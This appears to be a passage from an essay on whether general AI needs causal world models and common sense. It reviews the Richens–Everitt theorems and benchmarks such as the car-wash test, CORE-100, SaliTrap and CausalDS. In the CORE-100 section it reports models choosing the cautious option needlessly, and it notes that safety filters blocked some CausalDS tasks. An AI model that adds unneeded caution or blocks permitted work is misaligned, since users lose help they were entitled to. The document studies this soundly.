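Richens and Everitt represent a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those the agent meets later, as an intervention on the network. They allow only local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing a temperature at 20 degrees, adding five degrees to it, or swapping yes and no. In a mixture, one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. They chose this restriction because local interventions can be defined without knowing which way the arrows point, so the proof doesn't assume the causal knowledge it is supposed to derive.

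The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have taken a particular drug. The doctor knows this and has to judge each patient's risk correctly from the first day, without experimenting.

They prove three theorems:

- **Theorem 1** covers a perfect agent. In almost all environments, an observer who knows the payoffs and sees the agent's best decisions under every mixture of local interventions can work out the whole causal network upstream of the payoff, both the arrows and the probabilities.
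- **Theorem 2** covers an imperfect one. If the agent's regret never exceeds δ, its decisions determine an approximate network. For small δ the errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may go missing.
- **Theorem 3** is the converse. Anyone who has the correct network can find the best decisions after any shift, for any payoff that depends on its variables. An approximate network gives decisions with low regret.

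So in this setting, coping well with all the shifts and having an approximately correct causal model amount to the same knowledge.

The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the hospital example, suppose the agent bets on whether a patient will recover and wins one point if it is right. An observer who can see only the bets wants to find out the recovery rate when everyone gets the treatment. The observer sets up a mixture in which everyone gets the treatment with probability q, and otherwise an intervention prevents recovery. The agent bets on recovery at q = 1 and against it at q = 0. In between, the chance of recovery is 0.7q, so a perfect agent switches when 0.7q = 0.5, at q ≈ 0.71. The observer doesn't know the 0.7, but can see the switch and calculate 0.5 / 0.71 ≈ 0.7.

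The observer then repeats this with the treatment withheld. The agent now switches at q = 0.83, which gives a recovery rate of 0.6. The two rates differ, so the treatment affects recovery. In a bigger network, the observer sets every variable but one, varies those settings, and sees which changes affect the remaining variable. Doing this for each variable builds up the network arrow by arrow. An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late, which causes the errors in Theorem 2.

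An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives a more intuitive reason to expect such a result. To control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to know how the outcome's direct causes affect it. To cope with disturbances to those causes, the agent also has to know what affects them, and so on upstream.

### How much the theorems assume

Richens and Everitt's proof assumes that an agent's decision does not change the part of the world that determines its payoff. That holds for a system that reads X-rays but not for a robot, whose every movement alters what it faces next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without this assumption, and they seem to have been right. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version in which the agent's actions do affect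 its environment.

The best decision must also depend on the state of the world, because an agent with one option that is always best could choose it without knowing that state.

The phrase "almost all environments" excludes finely tuned cases in which a variable matters without affecting any decision. For example, if a variable affects how widely the outcome varies but not its average, an agent that cares only about the average will never respond to it, so its decisions won't reveal the connection. Such cases have probability zero in the same sense as before.

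By far the most demanding assumption is that the agent does well after local interventions on any variable in the environment, including variables it can't see, and after any mixture of them. No human doctor could do this for everything that affects a patient's health. Richens and Everitt write that they have "resolved this conjecture", but Pearl's conjecture was about human-level AI, and they replaced "human-level" with a kind of robustness that people don't have. They expect an agent that copes with fewer of these shifts to have learned a less complete causal model. This is plausible, but the theorems don't establish how much less complete it would be, and an AGI by any of the definitions in the previous section might manage with an incomplete model, as people do.

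Narrow systems can get by with even less. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes accurately, but researchers who examined it and similar programs found that the programs had not learned the physics of protein folding. Such a program could plausibly fail on proteins in conditions unlike those in its data, but that may not matter within its own task.

The proofs also establish less than the word "model" suggests. They show that someone could extract the information in a causal network from the agent's policy by asking enough questions. They leave open whether the agent contains anything like a diagram, or consults one when it decides.

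### New goals need less than new environments

An agent can be general by coping with a changed world or by pursuing new goals in a world that stays the same, as an office assistant does most days. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied the second sort of generality in *General agents contain world models*.

The environment has a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. For each state s, action a and next state s′, the action has a fixed probability P of leading from s to s′. The complete table of these probabilities is the world model. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

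They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can extract an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Some values show how this works.

| True probability P | Depth of goals n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

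Longer goals force the agent to know more. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model if the goals are long enough. The model may still be inaccurate about rare events. In the last row, the error may be larger than the event's probability, so the agent might not know that the event can happen.

This proof also relies on a switch in the agent's choice. The observer gives the agent a goal that requires trying action a in state s a total of n times. At the start, the agent must commit to getting the result s′ either at most r times or more than r times. When r is small, a good agent picks "more than r". As the observer raises r, the agent switches to "at most r" at around the median number of successes. If n is 100 and the agent switches at about 30, the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ is about 0.3.

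None of this applies to an agent that optimizes only for the next step. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can perform perfectly while its behavior reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it has to identify the best action but not estimate how likely that action is to work.

They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging for the theorem's relevance to real systems, which also fail completely at some things, but the test environment was very small.

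This world model contains less causal knowledge than the networks of Richens and Everitt. Suppose that air pressure and a barometer's needle always change together, and that none of the agent's actions can move the needle. To plan, the agent only has to predict how the pair will change. It doesn't need to know which one moves the other. But if somebody pushes the needle by hand, an agent that thinks the needle moves the pressure will expect a storm. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A system could therefore do well at every task in a familiar office without knowing which of two things causes the other.

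Several papers have since loosened the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result on new goals to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. This matters for language models, which usually have some randomness in their output and never see everything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, showed that the agent only needs to do well on average over a set of test goals, not on every one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats the results on changed environments and on new goals as parallel lines of work.

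Nayebi also proved that even an agent that performs perfectly on all these goals need not have the information to answer counterfactual questions. Its performance guarantees that it knows what each action would do, but not what would have happened in a particular case had it acted differently. So the theorems support Pearl's view on interventions but not on counterfactuals, the top level of his hierarchy. An AGI may well need counterfactuals to do science or settle a lawsuit, but the argument for that would have to come from what those tasks require.

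### Whether anyone has to build the model in

The theorems hold for any agent that performs well enough, whatever its design and training. They therefore give little support to Pearl's proposal that engineers equip learning machines with tools for causal reasoning. If a neural network that learned everything by trial and error copes with enough shifts, it has learned a causal model even though no one built one in.

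These results do rule out general ability without any model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly. Richens and colleagues reply that an agent can't achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps without learning how its environment works, whether or not its designers meant it to. They add that since the difficulty of learning a world model can't be avoided, it may be better to give the system an explicit one that can be trained and inspected. That is reasonable engineering advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

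Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of the explicit approach. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system with a separate world model that predicts an abstract description of what will happen next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The system would plan by trying out actions in this model and choosing those it predicts will best meet its objectives. LeCun thinks predicting text is a poor way to acquire the same knowledge. Babies learn how objects behave by watching and handling them, long before they can read, and much of what they learn is too obvious for anyone to write down.

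He may be right that his design would learn faster or from less data. The theorems can't settle this, because they concern what a capable agent must know, not how it learned it. The hierarchy theorem also applies to his proposal, since video that a system only watches is observational data, like the hospital's records. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes models that predict what comes next from models that predict how the environment responds to an action, and planning requires the second kind.

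### Parrots and experimenters

The usual objection to language models is that they learn from text people wrote and never do anything themselves. Matej Zečević and colleagues named the objection in their 2023 paper *Causal Parrots*, which argued that language models may talk about causes but are not causal. When a model correctly answers that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, they suspect it is repeating a connection already in its training text. Richens and Everitt note that language models had achieved the best scores on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagreed about whether this was real causal reasoning.

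*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that any system learning only from observational data, including nearly all current language models, is provably restricted to association. If such a model appears to reason about causes, it must be drawing on regularities in its training data.

The proof doesn't extend to models that learn from text. The hierarchy theorem applies to the hospital's records because they contain only how ill each patient was, who got the treatment and who recovered. Text also includes reports of interventions, such as clinical trials, repair manuals, and complaints about what happened after somebody installed an update. A model that reads "we tossed a coin for each patient, and 70% of the treated recovered against 60% of the rest" has received the result of an intervention, even though it only read about it.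 Other text states causal assumptions, such as that doctors save a drug for the sickest patients, and the theorem doesn't rule out causal conclusions drawn from data plus assumptions.

Zhu describes how predicting the next word could teach a model about actions. If a text gives a situation and a goal, the next words may describe what someone did in response, so predicting them is practice in choosing actions. If the text describes an action, the next words may be its result. If it describes the situation before and after, the next words may explain what someone did in between. One training method therefore covers several kinds of causal prediction, although nobody designed it to.

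There is also some direct evidence that prediction can produce a working model. Researchers trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, giving it only lists of moves. It developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that could not arise in its training data. Richens and Everitt compare this to a causal model. But Othello is an easy case because it has simple rules and no hidden confounders.

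The parrot argument is still a fairly serious claim about what current models can do. Pearl asked for machines that could predict the effects of interventions they had not met before. A model might know the results of ten thousand trials and still be unable to make such predictions about a causal system that nobody has described. Only experiments on causal reasoning can show whether current models have this weakness. The theorems also show that if the training data and assumptions of any learning machine fit two different causal networks, no method can reliably tell which is right, and a machine that guesses wrong will fail when conditions change.

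An agent can escape this by collecting better data. A coding agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again is performing an intervention, and GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of unfamiliar games in much the same way. Pearl wrote in the same 2018 paper that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that AI planning systems learn them by trying out actions. Bareinboim and colleagues put reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, at the second level because it also learns by trying actions.

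How much an agent can learn this way depends on what it can change. It can rerun a program a thousand times in an afternoon, but it can't raise interest rates to see what happens, or ban cigarettes, to use Pearl's example. To work out the effects of such policies, it has to combine other people's data with assumptions about what causes what, as economists and doctors do, and it can get those assumptions wrong in the same ways.

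## Experiments on common-sense reasoning

Besides a causal model, people most often say AI lacks common sense. The complaint is nearly as old as the field. In 1959 John McCarthy, who had named the field, published *Programs with Common Sense*. He proposed that a program has common sense if it works out for itself the immediate consequences of what it knows and what people tell it. In his main example, he is at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to get to the airport. The program should conclude that he has to walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

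General intelligence is said to need common sense because people leave so much unsaid. Recipe writers, for example, don't explain that eggs have to come out of their shells. The makers of a system with one task can give it the facts it needs, but they won't think of every fact needed for thousands of tasks, so a general system has to supply the missing ones itself. In a 2015 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued that machines would need basic knowledge of time, space, objects and people to match humans at language, vision or robotics. One of their examples was whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. They judged that progress had been slow and that no existing method, including writing facts by hand and mining the web for them, would be enough by itself.

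### Winograd schemas and their successors

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of paired sentences, which they named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. The two sentences have the same grammatical structure, so a machine would seem to need to know something about containers to work out what "it" refers to.

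At a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. Language models then did far better with a simple method, in which the tester replaces the pronoun with each noun it could refer to and checks which sentence the model gives a higher probability. By 2019, models with extra training on similar sentences had passed 90%. Davis and Morgenstern later helped write a history of the test, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

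Researchers had meanwhile built bigger tests. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe four of the most popular. WinoGrande is a larger collection of Winograd-style problems, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Social IQA covers people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the use of objects. According to *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), the best models now perform close to human level on most earlier tests of common sense. Even fairly small models do well on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which people scored 89% when it came out in 2019. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters answered 91% of a sample of 200 questions correctly, and one with 4 billion answered 82.5%.

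As described earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for common sense. That would settle the question if these tests measured what their designers hoped.

### A car wash 50 metres away

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants a common-sense question of the kind McCarthy studied. The user said they wanted to wash their car and asked whether to walk or drive to the car wash, which was 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

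Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models, then ran the question on 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 correctly chose driving on a single try. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time.

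Opper also had a polling company put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better than that. Most of the other 2,850 people presumably knew that a car wash needs a car but read the question too fast.

Opper has a commercial interest here, because it sells a way of adding helpful context to prompts and the article recommends this as a remedy. But it published the data, and the models' explanations are worth reading. On the single try, two Perplexity models chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten reruns, one of the two, Sonar, made the same argument every time but recommended walking.

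The question was also no longer new. In two later polls by Opper, both titled *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.2 chose driving in one and all six models did in the other. One of the six, Sonar Pro, cited articles about the car-wash test in its answer. A model can use such articles to pass the test without being any better at other questions of the same kind.

### Moving the car wash

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked at what tips a model towards one answer. They took seven models that anyone can download, which let them read off the probability of each answer directly. Their score is

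s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

so a positive score favours walking. They placed the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

Washing a car requires taking it to the car wash, whatever the distance, so a model that decided on that basis would clearly favor driving, with about the same score at every distance. None of the seven models did this. In each one, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance in much the same way as the preference for walking to get coffee. The need for the car only made the models somewhat more inclined to drive at every distance.

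| Model | Shortest distance at which it would drive to the car wash | Shortest distance at which it would drive for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

GPT-OSS-20B would tell its user to walk to a car wash two kilometres away. GPT-OSS-120B gets the original question right because it has little preference for walking even when the errand is coffee, not because it gives the car more weight than Qwen3.5-27B does. At 10 metres, changing the errand from coffee to a car wash lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score for walking from 0.9 to −2.1, a drop of 3.0. The same change lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 6.1 to 2.4, a drop of 3.7, but that model still chose walking.

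Li and colleagues measured these scores before the model had written anything, so the scores describe its first inclination, which can differ from its answer after some reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six wordings of the question in this study, but it was right only once in ten tries in Opper's test. The seven models were all open, and none was among the strongest available.

### Taking away the reason to drive

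To see how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 142 everyday questions with an unstated requirement and tested 14 models on them, including some of the leading ones of early 2026. The models got 84% right on average. They did worst, at 62%, when something, such as the car, had to be at the destination. Their averages for the other kinds of requirement, such as a shop's opening hours or a load too heavy to carry, ranged from 82% to 93%.

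Even the right answers are hard to interpret. A model may answer "drive" because it accounts for the need to have the car there, or because it always recommends driving. To tell these apart, one can ask whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. Only the model that accounts for where the car needs to be switches to walking.

Li and colleagues built a second test, CORE-100, out of such pairs. Each of its 100 scenarios offers a cautious option, such as driving, and an easier one, such as walking. In one version an unstated requirement makes the cautious option necessary. The other version differs by a word or so and removes the requirement, for instance by turning a couch that someone has to move into a lamp. Their measure is selectivity:

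S = P(cautious option when the requirement holds) − P(cautious option when it doesn't)

A model that always switches its answer correctly scores 1. One that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it would get full marks on the car-wash question. Levesque's schemas similarly came in pairs with opposite answers.

Li and colleagues used human judgments as the answer key. They had five raters judge each version of 141 draft scenarios and kept the 100 on which the raters agreed closely enough. They then gave each version of those scenarios to ten models seven times.

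| | Cautious option when needed | Cautious option when not needed | Selectivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| **Human raters** | **96%** | **10%** | **0.867** |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 |
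| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, and one was slightly more selective. At the top of the table, the margins of error for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 include the human figure. Li and colleagues point out that this figure favours the raters, because their agreement also determined which scenarios were kept.

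Every model was needlessly cautious more often than it missed a requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, so it would have ranked first on a conventional test, but it ranks fourth among the models here. It's unclear how much this matters to users. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while walking to the car wash defeats the purpose of the trip, so a model in doubt has some reason to recommend driving. But that recommendation doesn't show that the model worked out which situation it was in.

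The original failure also persisted. In the 16 scenarios where something had to be present, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models on average chose driving less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 16 scenarios right, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem is too sweeping.

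### Traps and brainteasers

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, set a harder test by asking for plans that can't work. The 1,145 requests in their benchmark, SaliTrap, are full of numbers that make them look like calculation problems, but each involves something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes only if it points out the problem and declines to produce the plan.

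The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time, and the weakest model, MiniMax-M2.7, passed 8.8%. Models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers.

These figures are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the requests to cause failure. They tried each draft on a strong model, kept those it got wrong, and rewrote the rest to hide the trap better. They say the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are.

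BrainBench is smaller and broader. Tang wrote 100 questions in 20 categories and gave them to eight Claude and GPT models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason, got 80.3% right, and GPT-4o got 39.7%. The models averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth but 40% on questions of the car-wash type, which were among the hardest. Extra reasoning raised scores by only about three points overall and lowered them in some categories.

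Tang says that any human would answer these questions correctly in seconds, but BrainBench has no formal human baseline, and Opper's poll suggests that more than a quarter of people might not. Some questions are also ambiguous. One is whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider when the internet is down. Tang's answer is to call, but a person with a smartphone could sensibly google them over the mobile network. All eight models failed the same three questions every time. Tang attributes this to shared blind spots, but without human answers it's hard to rule out errors in the answer key. Li and colleagues had to discard scenarios for this reason. In one, the models were supposed to know that household bleach is unsuitable for a swimming pool, but people can in fact use it.

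SaliTrap and BrainBench also use another AI model to grade the answers, which must be done carefully. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which hidden requirement a pair was about and had it grade both versions. It marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to the version where the requirement no longer applied.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that recommends walking to a car wash may not have learned that the car has to be there, or it may have learned this and failed to use it. More training data might fix the first problem but would help much less with the second.

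Most of the evidence suggests that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't reliably use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended driving in four of Opper's ten runs, and in one of them explained that the car has to be at the car wash. In another run with the same prompt, it recommended walking because the trip would take less than a minute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash but still recommended walking.

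Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tested this more systematically on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each version of the prompt 20 times. The model answered the bare question correctly 0% of the time. Adding facts about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised this to 30%. Telling the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised it to 85%, although those instructions contain no facts about cars. The knowledge must already have been in the model, and having to state the task brought it out. However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the same instructions worked 100 times out of 100 on the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0% to 30% of the time inside the long prompt of a working product.

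Wu and colleagues also conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. They collected cases in which a model had noticed the impossibility but gone ahead with the plan, then asked the underlying question by itself, without the numbers and the request for a plan. Each of the four models gave a sound answer in over 90% of these cases. But the model had already shown in these cases that it knew about the problem, so the experiment doesn't answer the more interesting question of whether models also had the knowledge when they never noticed the trap.

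Complying after noticing the trap may not be a failure of common sense. A person who gets a silly request from a customer will sometimes just do the sum. Wu and colleagues also overstate how often models do this, because their calculation leaves out every case in which the model noticed the trap and refused. They report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86% of the cases in which it noticed the trap, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 53%. With the refusals included, the shares are about 60% for GLM-5.1 and under 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

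If models have the knowledge, better prompts should bring it out. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check feasibility first raised its score on SaliTrap. Yet every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a prompt that made a model more likely to call any request impossible would also raise its score. Jo's experiment has the same weakness, since driving is always the right answer. Li and colleagues tested three such prompts on four models using their pairs, which would reveal this kind of bias. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was absent, made DeepSeek R1 far too cautious and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

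Current models seem to have most of the everyday facts these tests require but to apply them unreliably. That is better than Davis and Marcus feared in 2015, but it isn't common sense as McCarthy defined it. His definition requires drawing the consequences without help, and a model that needs the task spelt out first doesn't do that.

### What the scores predict

A model can rank high on one test of common sense and low on another. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model on CORE-100, ahead of the human raters, but came tenth out of 12 on SaliTrap. GPT-5.4 was second from last on CORE-100 and fourth on SaliTrap. Some disagreement is natural because the tests differ in format and in what they reward, but it seems unlikely that both are good measures of a single ability.

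Gevers and Daelemans examined this more thoroughly in August 2026. They ran 23 models on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, then on eight tasks that should draw on the same everyday knowledge. The eight tasks included recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests, tracking a character's false beliefs, and judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible.

The benchmarks predicted performance on the last two tasks fairly well. A model's rank on WinoGrande, for example, had a correlation of 0.88 with its rank on the false-belief task. For most of the other tasks the relationship was weak or depended on the scoring method, and for conversational implication (what a speaker suggests without saying it) it was sometimes negative. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places. The three best models on a benchmark and the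 three best on a task usually had about one model in common, or none. A benchmark of social reasoning was not consistently better than the others at predicting performance on social tasks.

Some of the success may reflect general ability rather than common sense. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for a model's size, its family and its scores on unrelated tests such as algebra and grammar, no correlation remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, however, the analysis could have missed a real correlation. In a separate check, common-sense scores improved predictions for model families left out of the analysis, again mainly on false beliefs and physical events.

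Other researchers had published cleaned-up versions of all four benchmarks, with ambiguous questions removed or the wording changed, but these predicted the tasks no better than the originals did. A paraphrased version of WinoGrande was a much worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.35 for false beliefs, compared with 0.88 for the original.

All 23 models were open, had at most 72 billion parameters, and came from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 that others have long since overtaken. Several of the tasks had fewer than 100 questions. The results might differ for stronger models, but those score close together near the top of these benchmarks, so the differences between their scores would be even less useful for prediction.

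### The newest models

Li and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Tang, and Gevers and Daelemans all tested models older than GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4, so the failure rates they reported are at best evidence about the models of early and mid-2026.

Some of the newer models have been tested on SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. Each model answers every question five times, and the human baseline is 83.7%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The title of the benchmark's own page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, refers to the first round, in which people beat all 13 models and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. People were still ahead in November 2025, when the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 81.9%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter.

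The title is now out of date. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives these results for 8 September 2026:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| **People** | **83.7%** |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |

Tabbit, which makes a web browser with built-in AI, marks the figures as unverified and lists no score for Gemini 4. The human baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, the margin of error is about five points either way, so it is fair to say that the best models have matched people, but not that they have surpassed them. SimpleBench has no paired questions, so a model that has learned to answer as if questions contain a trick would score higher, just as a model that always answers "drive" does on the car-wash question. Still, the rise from 42% to 87% in about two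 years seems too large for that alone to explain.

Models still make odd mistakes. *Fable Falls On Its Face*, an August 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, describes how Fable 5 missed the joke in a popular maths meme and miscounted the fingers in a picture of a hand. When a reader repeated the tests, Fable counted the fingers correctly every time but still missed the joke, so a single failure of this kind is about as weak a piece of evidence as a single success. The post also says that Fable had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, a few weeks earlier. That would be impossible if common sense had to come before every other kind of advanced thinking. The 1959 argument is more convincing for work in which people leave most of the facts unstated than for mathematical conjectures, which state almost all of them.

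## Experiments on causal reasoning

People use "causal reasoning" for at least three abilities. One is recalling causal facts, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Another is answering a causal question somebody else has posed, using data they supply. The hardest is finding an unknown cause by choosing which experiments to run. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between the first and the third with a crystal. A model can find out whether temperature affects the crystal's resonance frequency by looking it up, if somebody has already discovered the answer, or by changing the temperature and measuring the frequency.

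### Recalled facts and worked problems

Early tests mostly covered recall and questions that supplied the information needed to answer them. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reports that GPT models tended to infer causes where there were none, possibly because texts mark causes with words like "therefore" but seldom mention that two events are unrelated. The best-known benchmark, CLadder, published by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023, has about 10,000 problems spread over Pearl's three levels of causation. Each problem states the causal network and all the numbers needed, so the model only has to do the right calculation (*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). The answers are yes or no, so guessing gets about half of them right. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the original scores as 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0%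 for GPT-4. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 90% or higher on most measures and about 70% on its weakest. The same paper found three patterns in how CLadder's problems are generated that could let a model predict answers without any causal reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues report that strong models also do very well on simple counterfactual tests, which change only one fact. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) instead gave six models 220 open questions, many adapted from websites for speculation such as xkcd's What If and AlternateHistory. One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on.

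Such questions have no single right answer, so Wang and colleagues graded the explanation. GPT-5.4 split each answer into claims and causal links, and checked whether the answer supported each link. It also marked the answer against a list of points that a good answer to that question should cover. The final score is the average of the scores from these two checks. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 second with 59.1% and GLM-5.1 last with 52.0%. The most common fault in weak answers was naming a plausible consequence without the causal steps that lead to it.

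Wang and colleagues suspect that fluent stories often hide fragile reasoning. They may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for this. The first half of the grade measures whether an answer spells out a link, regardless of whether the link is true, so an answer loses marks for skipping an obvious step but may not lose any for carefully describing a false mechanism. Scores from people who checked the grading correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.83. However, the ranking compares models only with each other, and a historian asked the same question might also score below 65%.

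### Answering a stated question from data

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests agents on tasks closer to an analyst's job. Each task has a short story, a table of data and a question. A hidden causal model generated the data, so the graders know the correct answer. The agent can write and run code. For some questions, the correct response is that the data are not enough to determine an answer.

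In one task, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the subsoil, which is unmeasured, affects both irrigation and erosion. The agent has to say which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation on erosion, or that the effect can't be determined. The subsidy is what statisticians call an instrument, because it influences irrigation and affects erosion only through irrigation. Instruments are useful, but they don't give the average effect without further assumptions. The most common reasoning error in the benchmark was claiming that an effect could be determined when it couldn't, usually because the story contained an instrument.

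Every model recovered the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly. On an exam of 100 tasks modelled on real datasets, GPT-6 Astra came first and got 96% of the right-or-wrong tasks correct. On a harder exam of 200 tasks, most of which had badly corrupted measurements, Astra again got the most right-or-wrong tasks correct (90%). But it came fourth overall, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because it gave poor margins of error for its estimates.

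The models were generally overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and three quarters of the misses were intervals centred near the true value but too narrow. Models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The ranking also partly reflects factors other than reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 came fifth on the first exam, partly because its provider's safety filters blocked some tasks. It came second on the harder exam, from which Leban and colleagues had removed scenes that triggered the filters.

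### Choosing the experiments

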